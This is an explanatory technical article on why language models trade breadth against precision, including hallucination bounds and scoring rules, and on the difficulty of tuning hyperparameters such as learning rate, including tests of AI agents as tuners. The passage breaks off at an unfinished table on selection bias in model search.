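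Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, which equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence from the true distribution to the model. The entropy here is 0.74, so the broad model has a loss of 1.10 and the other model has a loss of 2.34. Training therefore favours the broad model, although a third of its answers are faulty.

Leaving out a valid output can increase a model's loss by any amount, and the loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the text. Errors increase the loss only because they use up probability that valid outputs could have had. A model that puts 10% of its probability on nonsense and otherwise matches the truth has a loss just 0.105 higher than that of a perfect model.

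The divergence in the opposite direction would favour the narrow model, but nobody can compute it from text alone. It requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, and a collection of texts doesn't give the probability of a new sentence. A model that matched the text perfectly would have zero divergence in both directions, so the choice of direction matters only for imperfect models.

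### Learning to generate from examples

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets up a formal game for studying whether a better algorithm with unlimited data could have both breadth and precision. In the game, a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes them all. After each step, the algorithm outputs a string it hasn't seen. It can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but nobody tells it which candidate is correct or whether its outputs are valid.

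The algorithm succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are valid and new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list (one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). This was surprising because Gold had shown in 1967 that the related task of identifying the right candidate is impossible for many such lists.

An example with numbers instead of sentences shows how generating can be easier than identifying. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set containing it and all larger integers. If the adversary has revealed 5, 9 and 7, the algorithm can safely output 10. The algorithm never makes an error if it always outputs one more than the largest number so far, but doing so doesn't determine whether 4 is valid.

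The general algorithm has a similar weakness. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) describes it as keeping a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before. It generates from smaller and smaller sets, which avoids errors but limits the range of its output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether another algorithm could avoid this narrowing.

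### Consistency and breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most interesting lists no ordinary text generator can. They studied generators that learn from random samples of the target language, and defined two properties:

- A generator is consistent if the probability that all its possible outputs are valid and new approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.
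- It has breadth if the probability that its possible outputs include every valid string outside the samples approaches 1.

These definitions correspond to the two divergences. The divergence from truth to model is infinite if there is a valid string the model cannot produce, and the divergence from model to truth is infinite if the model can produce an invalid string.

By the theorem, no generator is both consistent and broad for any list where identification is impossible, provided that a program can work out whether the generator could ever produce a given string. Generators that write one token at a time meet this condition, so the theorem covers today's language models. The proof is by contradiction. If a generator's possible outputs were exactly the valid strings, a program could compare them with each candidate, string by string, and eventually settle on the right one. That would be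 identification, which is impossible for these lists, so no such generator exists.

In the example with integers, suppose an algorithm achieved both properties, and the adversary starts by revealing 0, 1, 2 and so on. The language could be "0 and above", so at some point the algorithm's possible outputs must be exactly the remaining numbers of that set. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm has switched to "−1 and above", then reveals −2, and so on forever. Over the whole game, the adversary reveals every integer, so the language is the set of all integers. Yet the algorithm's outputs repeatedly left out infinitely many negative numbers, so it never achieved lasting breadth.

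#### Which weaker goals remain possible?

A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), removed the condition on generators and determined which lists allow which goals. The answer depends on a condition that Angluin published in 1980, which requires every candidate to have a finite set of telltale examples that are not all contained in any smaller candidate inside it. The set of all integers has no telltale examples, because any finite collection of integers also fits the candidate "the smallest of them and above".

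The weak version of Angluin's condition allows a smaller candidate that is missing only finitely many strings. The table gives the condition a list must meet for each combination of gaps and errors.

| Valid strings the generator misses | No errors | Finitely many possible errors | Infinitely many possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Angluin's condition | weak condition | any countable list |
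| Finitely many | weak condition | weak condition | any countable list |
| Any number, if infinitely many remain | any countable list | any countable list | any countable list |

For example, let the candidates be the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number, the set that lacks only that number. After n examples, a generator can output every unseen number above n. Once n passes the missing number, the generator makes no errors, and it always misses only finitely many valid numbers. But its set of outputs never stops changing. If a generator must eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs, missing finitely many strings is as hard as missing none.

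Kalavasis and colleagues point out that even the weak condition rules out the regular languages, which are much simpler than human ones. The bottom row of the table is always possible without errors, but it includes both generators that cover half of a language and ones that cover almost nothing. Kleinberg and Wei have since designed an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language.

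Breadth without errors becomes possible for every countable list if the algorithm sees both valid and invalid strings, correctly labelled. In the integer example, the algorithm can guess "all integers" until it sees an invalid number, and from then on guess the set that starts at the smallest valid number so far. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. Real feedback is much weaker, since people label few outputs and sometimes label them wrongly.

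### How much do these theorems apply to finite models?

A real model has a maximum output length, so it can produce only finitely many texts, and its training data could in principle include every valid one. This is of little practical use, because 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems consider only whether a generator can produce a string, not how often it does. An ordinary language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so it has complete breadth but is inconsistent, even if its chance of an error is one in a billion billion. Users care about the error rate, which the theorems do not quantify. Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem how much of a language a generator must miss if it may err at a given rate, which amounts to finding the Pareto front.

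The positive result guarantees only that the algorithm makes finitely many errors. If the list is infinite, there is no limit on how many steps it may take before the last error.

### Calibration and rare facts

A separate line of work on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, does give error rates. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated language model must hallucinate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average. If it gives a thousand statements the same probability, that probability equals the average of their true probabilities, though the true probability of each statement may differ.

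The argument uses the missing mass, which is the chance that the next true statement from the same source is absent from the training data. An old rule estimates this chance as the share of training examples that occur exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays occur once, the missing mass is about 20%. A calibrated model assigns roughly that much probability to statements it hasn't seen. Nothing in the data distinguishes an unseen person's real birthday from the 364 wrong dates, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

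Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate one form of the result as

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − K(n + 1)/(δU),

where K is the largest possible number of facts, n the number of training statements, U the number of statements not in the training data, and δ the probability that the bound fails. Suppose there are a million facts among a trillion unseen statements, and δ is 1%. The last term is then 0.1 for 1,000 training statements and 1 for 10,000, at which point the bound is useless. Kalai and Vempala could replace n + 1 with 2, but only by assuming in addition that all unseen statements have the same expected probability.

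Das and Srivastava removed the dependence on n without that assumption. They also asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being badly calibrated. Their answer depends on innovation, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They proved that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, so giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing anything new.

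This conclusion assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That suits birthdays but not arithmetic. A calculator can output 4,817 + 2,906 = 7,723 without having seen it, because addition follows a rule. The framework also counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the data could produce it, so a true sentence that never occurs there is a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors in pretraining, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which don't.

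#### From classification to generation

An earlier version of that work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, covers errors of every kind and models that can answer "I don't know". It compares generating valid statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Take a model's own probabilities and accept a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Then test this classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. Kalai and colleagues proved that

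error rate of the generator ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − miscalibration,

where V is the number of valid statements.

The proof adds up two kinds of classifier mistake. If the classifier accepts a tenth of the false statements, each accepted statement has a probability above 1/E, so the model assigns at least a tenth of its probability to them. If the classifier rejects a tenth of the true ones, weighted by how often they occur, a calibrated model also assigns about a tenth of its probability to statements the classifier rejects. At most V/E of that can fall on valid statements, so the rest falls on errors. True and false statements each make up half of the classifier's test, which gives the factor of 2.

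Cross-entropy training tends to make the miscalibration in this formula small. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities down would lower the loss. No such improvement is left at a local minimum, so the argument holds even if training doesn't reach the global optimum, provided the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

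For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also give a bound for a finite number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

where s is the share of examples that occur once and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

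### Scoring that rewards guessing

These bounds apply to models that have only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that could avoid hallucinations entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, using a calculator for sums, and otherwise answering "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise calls hallucinations avoidable, because models can abstain. Both claims are compatible with the theorems, since such a system is badly calibrated and has much less breadth.

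Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after further training largely because of benchmarks. Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, the first model answers "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting 10 right. Benchmarks that count only correct answers rank the second model higher, by 70 to 60, although it made 30 false statements and the first made none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

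"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer.

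Under right-or-wrong scoring, simple arithmetic shows that a model gets a higher expected score by guessing than by declining to answer. The proof doesn't establish that this scoring is a main reason why hallucinations persist, because that depends on how developers train their models. Other incentives may also matter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the reward models used in training can favour long, confident answers over accurate ones.

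Models vary widely in how often they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 language models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" for unknown ones. Across all models, 33.6% of the answers assigned a nonexistent species to a group. The rate was 92% for the worst model, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, 2.5% for gpt-5 and 0.5% for gpt-5-nano. The last two models made five mistakes and one, too few to rank them against each other. The test also measures errors but not breadth, since a program that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score.

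### Sampling temperature

People who run a model can trade breadth for precision without retraining it by adjusting the sampling temperature T, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the effect on an invented model with four possible answers, each a single token.

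| Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, valid | 79.1% | 60% | 43.8% |
| Less common, valid | 19.8% | 30% | 31.0% |
| Rare, valid | 0.5% | 5% | 12.6% |
| Rare, false | 0.5% | 5% | 12.6% |

Lowering the temperature removes most of the errors here, but it removes rare valid answers just as thoroughly, because its effect depends only on an answer's probability and not on whether the answer is correct. Lowering the temperature can even make errors more frequent. If a model gives a wrong date a probability of 40% and two other dates 30% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the wrong date to 47%, and a temperature close to zero makes it almost certain.

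### How preference training narrows outputs

Preference training can separate rare truths from rare errors, because it uses people's judgements of the outputs. In a common form, a reward model learns to score answers the way people would, and the language model then trains to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the new model to the original one.

The hyperparameter β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The best solution multiplies each original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model matches the training text in the first example, giving 49.5% to A, 1% to F and 49.5% to B. Suppose also that people like both good answers but slightly prefer A, so the rewards are 1 for A, 0 for F and 0.8 for B.

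| β | A | F | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | below 0.001% | 11.9% |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | below 0.001% | 1.8% |

The faulty answer disappears, but at β = 0.05 so does almost all of B, and the result closely resembles the narrow model. The direction of the divergence makes this possible. Dropping one of two equally likely answers adds a penalty of only β × ln 2 in this formula, but it would make the pretraining loss infinite. Real training may not reach the best solution, so the table shows the direction of the objective's effect on diversity, but not how much diversity a particular model loses.

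Whether preference training reduces errors depends on the judgements it uses. According to Kalai and colleagues, several forms of it have reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But if a confident falsehood earns a higher reward, the same training makes that falsehood more likely.

Training after the first stage can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Its probabilities therefore became a poorer guide to when it should abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that even good calibration doesn't help users by itself, because a model's internal probabilities don't appear in its answers.

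## What makes hyperparameters hard to set?

The aim of choosing hyperparameters is to find the settings h that minimise

V(w(h)),

where w(h) stands for the weights that training with the settings h returns, and V for the loss on the validation set. These are whatever weights the run ends with, not the global optimum.

Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, define the goal as the lowest expected loss on new data, which V only estimates. They define a learning algorithm's tunability on a data set as its expected loss with default settings minus its expected loss with the best ones. If the difference is small, tuning isn't worth the effort. But measuring it requires the best settings, which the search is meant to find. They therefore predicted the results of untried settings from many earlier runs, using six classical algorithms that take much less computation to train than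 a large network.

Gradient descent on V(w(h)) is rarely practical, because computing each value of V requires a complete training run. These values are also noisy, because training again with the same settings but different random starting weights produces a different network. Many settings, such as the number of layers, have no gradient because they take only discrete values.

The learning rate does have a gradient, but it may be useless. In the one-weight example, 50 steps from w = 0 with a learning rate of r lead to

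w = 1.6 × (1 − (1 − 5r)⁵⁰).

The slope of w with respect to r is 400 × (1 − 5r)⁴⁹. This is about −2.3 at r = 0.38 and about −43,000 at r = 0.42, so a search that followed the slope would take small steps near the first value and enormous steps near the second.

### How a small change in the learning rate ruins a run

The slope differs so much because training works at a learning rate of 0.38 and fails at 0.42. Each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − 5r, which is −0.9 at the lower rate and −1.1 at the higher one. Both factors are negative, so w jumps past the optimum at every step, but it lands closer each time at 0.38 and further away at 0.42.

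| Learning rate | Factor per step | Distance after 50 steps | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | −0.9 | 0.008 | 0.1002 |
| 0.40 | −1 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.42 | −1.1 | 188 | 88,000 |

A small increase in the learning rate can make training diverge. When gradient descent minimises f(x) = 2.5x², for example, a learning rate of 0.38 shrinks the distance to the minimum by a tenth per step. A rate of 0.42 increases the distance by a tenth per step, which makes it about 117 times larger after 50 steps.

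The limit of 0.4 on the learning rate is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss, which is 5. With many weights, the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit, and researchers call that curvature the sharpness. The directions with low curvature determine how long training takes. For example, with curvatures of 5 and 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.38, the first weight halves its distance to the optimum in about 7 steps and the second in about 36. A higher learning rate would speed up the second weight, but above 0.4 the first would diverge. People therefore want a learning rate close to the limit, where a slight increase can make training diverge.

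#### Warm-up and loss spikes

In a real network, sharpness changes during training, and so does the limit it sets on the learning rate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured this in language models with 93 and 170 million weights. Sharpness was very low before training, rose sharply after the first update and then fell steeply. A learning rate that is safe later in the run can therefore be too high near the start.

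The standard remedy is warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero to its peak. When the researchers cut warm-up to only 16 steps, the loss jumped near the end of those steps (a loss spike) and then stayed flat for a while. Higher peak learning rates gave higher spikes. The one-weight example shows how the loss can stay flat. At a learning rate of 0.399, just below the limit, the distance to the optimum shrinks by only 0.5% per step.

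The length of the warm-up is another hyperparameter, and its best value depends on the peak learning rate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the best length grew in proportion to the peak for peaks between about 0.0005 and 0.004, but stayed at 1,024 steps when they doubled the peak again.

Earlier studies of smaller networks found that gradient descent tends to move from flat regions to sharp ones, the opposite of what happened here. A schedule that suits one kind of network may therefore be wrong for another. The limit of 2 divided by the sharpness is also only a guide, because its derivation assumes small deviations and leaves out the noise from small batches.

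Besides sharpness, instability can come from the scores a language model computes for every token before converting them into probabilities. If the scores grow very large, rounding errors can make training diverge. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 16 to 221 million weights, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They measured sensitivity to the learning rate as the average difference between the loss at each rate and the lowest of the seven losses. They capped the loss of a diverged run at that of an untrained network.

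For Stollenwerk and colleagues' largest model, sensitivity to the learning rate was 0.412 with the standard design. It fell to 0.061 when they kept the scores centred on zero by subtracting the average of the token vectors, and to 0.073 with an older technique that caps the scores. They warn against reading much into small differences between the remedies, because divergence is partly a matter of luck. Some of the difficulty of choosing a learning rate thus comes from the design of the network, and a better design can remove it.

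### Settings that depend on each other

If settings acted independently, people could tune them one at a time. Suppose instead that two settings, a and b, give a validation loss of

(a − b)² + 0.1(a + b − 10)².

Suppose two hyperparameters, a and b, are both set to 0 and the loss is 10. Changing only one of them lowers the loss to 9.1 at best, so each looks unimportant, but the loss is zero at a = b = 5. Probst and colleagues call the difference between the best result from tuning one hyperparameter and the result from tuning both the joint gain, which is 9.1 here. Alternating between a and b would eventually reach that point, but every trial requires a training run.

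Learning rate and batch size interact, because both affect how much the weights jitter around the optimum. Let s² be the variance of the gradient for a single example, so that it is s²/B for a batch of B examples. In the one-weight model with a small learning rate r, the weight then settles into a jitter with a variance of about

r × s²/(10B).

Halving the learning rate therefore reduces the jitter as much as doubling the batch size does.

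Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this prediction on language models partway through training. They divided the learning rate by 16 in one run, multiplied the batch size by 16 in another, and in a third divided the learning rate by 4 and multiplied the batch size by 4. The three loss curves were nearly identical. Dividing the learning rate by 4 without changing the batch size gave a clearly different curve. A run that started with small batches and increased them late in training ended with almost the same loss as a run with large batches throughout, and used only about a quarter of the text.

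Weight decay interacts with the learning rate too. Besides its effect on overfitting, it can act as a second learning rate, as Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explain. AdamW moves each weight by roughly r per step, whatever the size of the gradient, while weight decay of strength λ shrinks it by the fraction r × λ. The two effects balance when the weights reach a size proportional to √(r/λ). From then on, each step changes the weights by a fraction proportional to

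r/√(r/λ) = √(rλ).

A run with learning rate r = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 0.1 has the same product rλ, 0.0001, as a run with r = 0.0001 and λ = 1, so the weights eventually change by the same fraction per step in both. But before the gradient updates and weight decay balance, the first run moves the weights ten times as fast.

Interactions like these can make comparisons misleading. If someone adds layers to a network and keeps the old learning rate, the deeper network may do worse only because it needs a different rate. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, therefore recommends tuning the learning rate separately for each number of layers. It also warns that tuning more settings for each alternative increases the risk of tuning none of them well enough and drawing the wrong conclusion.

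### Four ways to search

**Grid search** tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting. With ten settings and five values for each, this takes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 runs. At one hour per run, a single computer would need more than 1,100 years. Much of this work is repetition. If one of the settings is the learning rate, for example, each of its five values is used in nearly two million runs.

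**Random search** draws every setting at random from a chosen range. The chance that 60 trials all miss the best 5% of configurations is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the best 5%. This holds for any number of settings. Sixty random trials also test 60 different learning rates, which helps if the learning rate matters and most of the other settings don't.

The best 5% of a range may still be bad if the range was chosen badly. If the range for the learning rate in the one-weight example were 0.41 to 1, every trial would diverge. How the program draws from the range also matters. If it draws evenly between 0.0001 and 1, nine in ten learning rates are above 0.1. Drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale puts a quarter of them in each tenfold interval, such as 0.001 to 0.01. Google advises checking whether the best results lie near the edge of the range, and widening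 it if they do.

**Bayesian optimisation** uses earlier results to choose the next trial:

1. Run a few configurations.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the validation loss of any untried configuration and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Pick the configuration with the best mix of low predicted loss and high uncertainty.
4. Run it, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the model predicts a loss of 3.00 for configuration A and 3.02 for configuration B, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05. One common rule subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction, which gives 2.98 for A and 2.92 for B. The program runs B first, although A has the lower predicted loss, because B might be much better. Google's guide recommends a more evenly spread form of random search for exploration, and Bayesian optimisation at the end, once people know which settings and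 ranges matter.

**Successive halving** saves money by stopping poor runs early. Despite the name, common versions keep the best third at each round. Starting from 81 configurations, it goes like this:

| Configurations | Training time for each | Total for the round |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 1 | 81 | 81 |

Even if every round restarts its runs from scratch, the total is 405 units of time, the same as five full runs. Training all 81 configurations in full would take 6,561 units.

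The saving depends on early results predicting final ones, which they may not do. The two weights with curvatures of 5 and 0.05, both starting at a distance of 1 from their optimum, are again an example. After one step, the loss above the minimum is more than 80 times higher with a learning rate of 0.38 than with 0.2, because the first weight is still bouncing from side to side. It is still higher with 0.38 after 27 steps, but after 81 steps it is less than a quarter of the loss with 0.2, because the second weight has moved faster all along. If the unit of time were one step, successive halving would have dropped the better learning rate long before then. In a real example, the strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues needed for repeated text showed its advantage only near the end of training.

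### Carrying settings over from small models

All four methods need many training runs. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes this as infeasible for the largest models, because even one full run is a major investment. Developers can still tune some settings after training, such as a decision threshold, because they apply when the model is in use. They can't do this with the learning rate, so they use small models to find a good value for the large one. They either fit a rule to the results of several small models or change how the network is set up so that the best value stays the same across model sizes.

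#### Fitted rules

In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) fitted a rule for the learning rate using models with 550 million to 3 billion weights. For a given model and amount of text, the validation loss plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate is roughly a parabola, so a few runs are enough to locate its lowest point. For example, if learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³·⁵ and 10⁻³ give losses of 2.60, 2.50 and 2.52, the parabola through these points is lowest at about 10⁻³·³³, or 0.00046.

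A second saving came from keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up. A single run then shows the loss for many amounts of text, and a power law extends the curve to amounts that nobody trained on. The resulting rule is

best learning rate = constant × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the text lowers it by about 22%.

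#### Maximal update parametrisation

The alternative is the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It deals with the width of a network, the number of units in a layer. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that in an ordinary network the size of the updates relative to the weights changes with width, so people have to find a new learning rate for every size.

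An optimiser such as Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, r. If a unit adds up n inputs, each about 1 in size, and all the weight changes push its output in the same direction, the output changes by about n × r. The same learning rate therefore changes the output 16 times as much in a layer that is 16 times as wide. To compensate, μP divides the learning rate by 16, and it also adjusts the size of the random starting weights. If a learning rate of 0.004 is best at a width of 256, the predicted best rate at a width of 4,096 is 0.00025.

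In some tests, a learning rate chosen on a narrow network works very well on wider ones. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that the learning rate found at a width of 128 was essentially optimal at all the larger widths tested.

#### Where the transfer fails

Kosson and colleagues found that the reasoning behind μP holds only briefly at the start of training. If the update matches the input, as it does when a batch contains a single example, the changes to the weights all push the output in the same direction. With a large batch, the update averages over many inputs and matches none of them closely. Then the same fractional change in the weights has about the same effect at every width, so a wider network no longer needs smaller changes.

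Under μP, a wider network gets smaller relative updates later in training even though it doesn't need them. Dividing the learning rate r by 16 while keeping the weight decay λ the same divides √(rλ), which sets the relative size of these updates, by 4. Multiplying λ by 16 keeps the product rλ constant, and several groups had already noticed that learning rates transfer well only with this change, which contradicts what μP prescribes for the later part of training. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly works as an extra warm-up, and that a stronger ordinary warm-up can largely replace it.

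Zhou, Xing and colleagues compared μP with their fitted rule at a larger scale. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The models with the fitted learning rate did better at both sizes. After further training on high-quality text, the 4-billion-weight model with the fitted learning rate correctly answered 43.5% of an English set of multiple-choice questions, and the μP model of the same size answered 42.2%. On a Chinese set, they scored 42.8% and 40.6%. Guessing would score 25%.

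These gaps are modest, and the comparison wasn't quite even, because the fitted rule used results from four model sizes and μP from only one. The fitted rule was also extrapolated only from 3 to 12 billion weights. Zhou, Xing and colleagues did not test how much further the rule can be extrapolated, and they are unsure whether the result holds for models that use all their weights for every token.

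Their explanation for the result is that many recent models already rescale some of the quantities inside the network, which prevents the instability that μP was designed to prevent. When they removed the rescaling, the instability came back. They also found no benefit from giving each part of the network its own learning rate. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), however, stresses the importance of the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. The two findings may be compatible, because a separate rate could matter for keeping the best learning rate the same across widths even if it doesn't lower the loss at any one width.

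Small and large runs also differ in more than width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best settings for a short run need adjusting for a longer one. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers disagree on whether the learning rate transfers across depth at all. Outside language models, *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which trains networks to replace slow calculations in particle physics, reports a clear instability when carrying the learning rate over to large networks. It also reports that the strength of measures against overfitting generally can't be transferred.

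### Good for one stage and worse for the next

Hyperparameters that are ideal for one training run may be wrong for the finished model. After pretraining a language model, developers usually train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. During pretraining, they normally let the learning rate decay towards zero, because this lowers the loss. *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a learning rate that stays constant after warm-up.

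| | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss after pretraining | 0.071 higher | 0.127 higher |
| Benchmark score after pretraining | 1.7 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
| Benchmark score after fine-tuning | 0.3 points higher | 1.1 points higher |

The table compares a constant learning rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure. The constant rate looked worse after pretraining and better after fine-tuning. With another stage of training in between, its lead after fine-tuning was 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate separately for each pretrained model, so a poorly chosen fine-tuning rate doesn't explain the result.

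A lead of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the difference was in the same direction in all four comparisons. Yano and colleagues also measured sharpness and found that models trained with a constant learning rate were in flatter regions, which they think explains why fine-tuning works better. This agrees with Zhou, Sun and colleagues' account of noise, in which a lower learning rate leads training into deeper but narrower basins. Yano and colleagues left more complicated later stages, such as reinforcement learning, to future work.

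The usual procedure picks the best model at each stage and passes it on to the next. With ten pretraining configurations and ten fine-tuning configurations, this takes ten runs of each kind. Finding the pair that gives the best final model takes the same ten pretraining runs but 100 fine-tuning runs. Since pretraining uses far more compute than fine-tuning, this better search may not need much more compute overall, provided that the developer has enough for ten pretraining runs.

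### Can AI agents do the tuning?

Language models know a lot about training networks, so researchers have tried letting them choose the settings. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine methods 24 hours to improve a language model with about 50 million weights, using five-minute training runs. Most methods could change 14 settings, while some agents could rewrite the training program instead. The original settings gave a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte of text.

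| Method | Best validation loss | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting the program | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

TPE and SMAC are related to Bayesian optimisation. CMA-ES samples configurations from a distribution around its current best guess, then moves and reshapes the distribution according to the results. The Qwen agent hardly improved on the original settings because it tried only small changes to them. Random search did better even though more than half of its runs crashed.

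Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents work best alongside classical methods. The combined method came first. Claude on its own did slightly worse than TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 means little because each method's results varied by about ten times as much over three repeats. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and a more capable model helped most with rewriting the program, so newer models may well do better.

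Agents are probably weak at keeping track of earlier trials. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) notes that most of them work from written summaries of past results, without a statistical model of the uncertainty, and proposes giving them such a model. Agents may also tune too little. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), adding explicit advice on tuning to an agent called AIDE improved its scores in seven of nine machine learning competitions.

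How well an agent tunes hyperparameters depends heavily on the task. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as step-by-step tuners. On the benchmark's scale, they all scored between 75.6 and 80.1 when tuning the pretraining of a language model, but from 2.2 to 56.8 when tuning training for mathematical reasoning.

Tuning isn't always the best use of an agent's time. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked on improving published models for scientific problems. The agent did much worse on every benchmark when it could only tune hyperparameters. On one data set of images from Mars, the gain was 4.3 with tuning alone and 46.4 when the agent could also replace the main part of the network. However, half of the published models had already been tuned, which left less for the restricted agent to find.

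Agents also run into the problem of changing scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent first tuned a network with 5.8 million weights on ten classes of images, then moved on to one with 22 million weights and 100 classes. Mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the first phase. In the second it raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent had carried over its earlier decision to leave mixup out, and rechecked such decisions only after a person prompted it. (The data changed along with the size, so either could be responsible.)

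### The winner of a search looks better than it is

Whether a person or an agent runs the search, the winning model's validation score is too high, and the excess can be large. Suppose that 100 trained models all have a true accuracy of 90%. On a validation set of 1,000 cases, their measured accuracies vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 measurements is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The winner therefore appears to be about 92.4% accurate, although it is no better than the other 99 models.

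| Models compared | Average excess in standard deviations | Apparent accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
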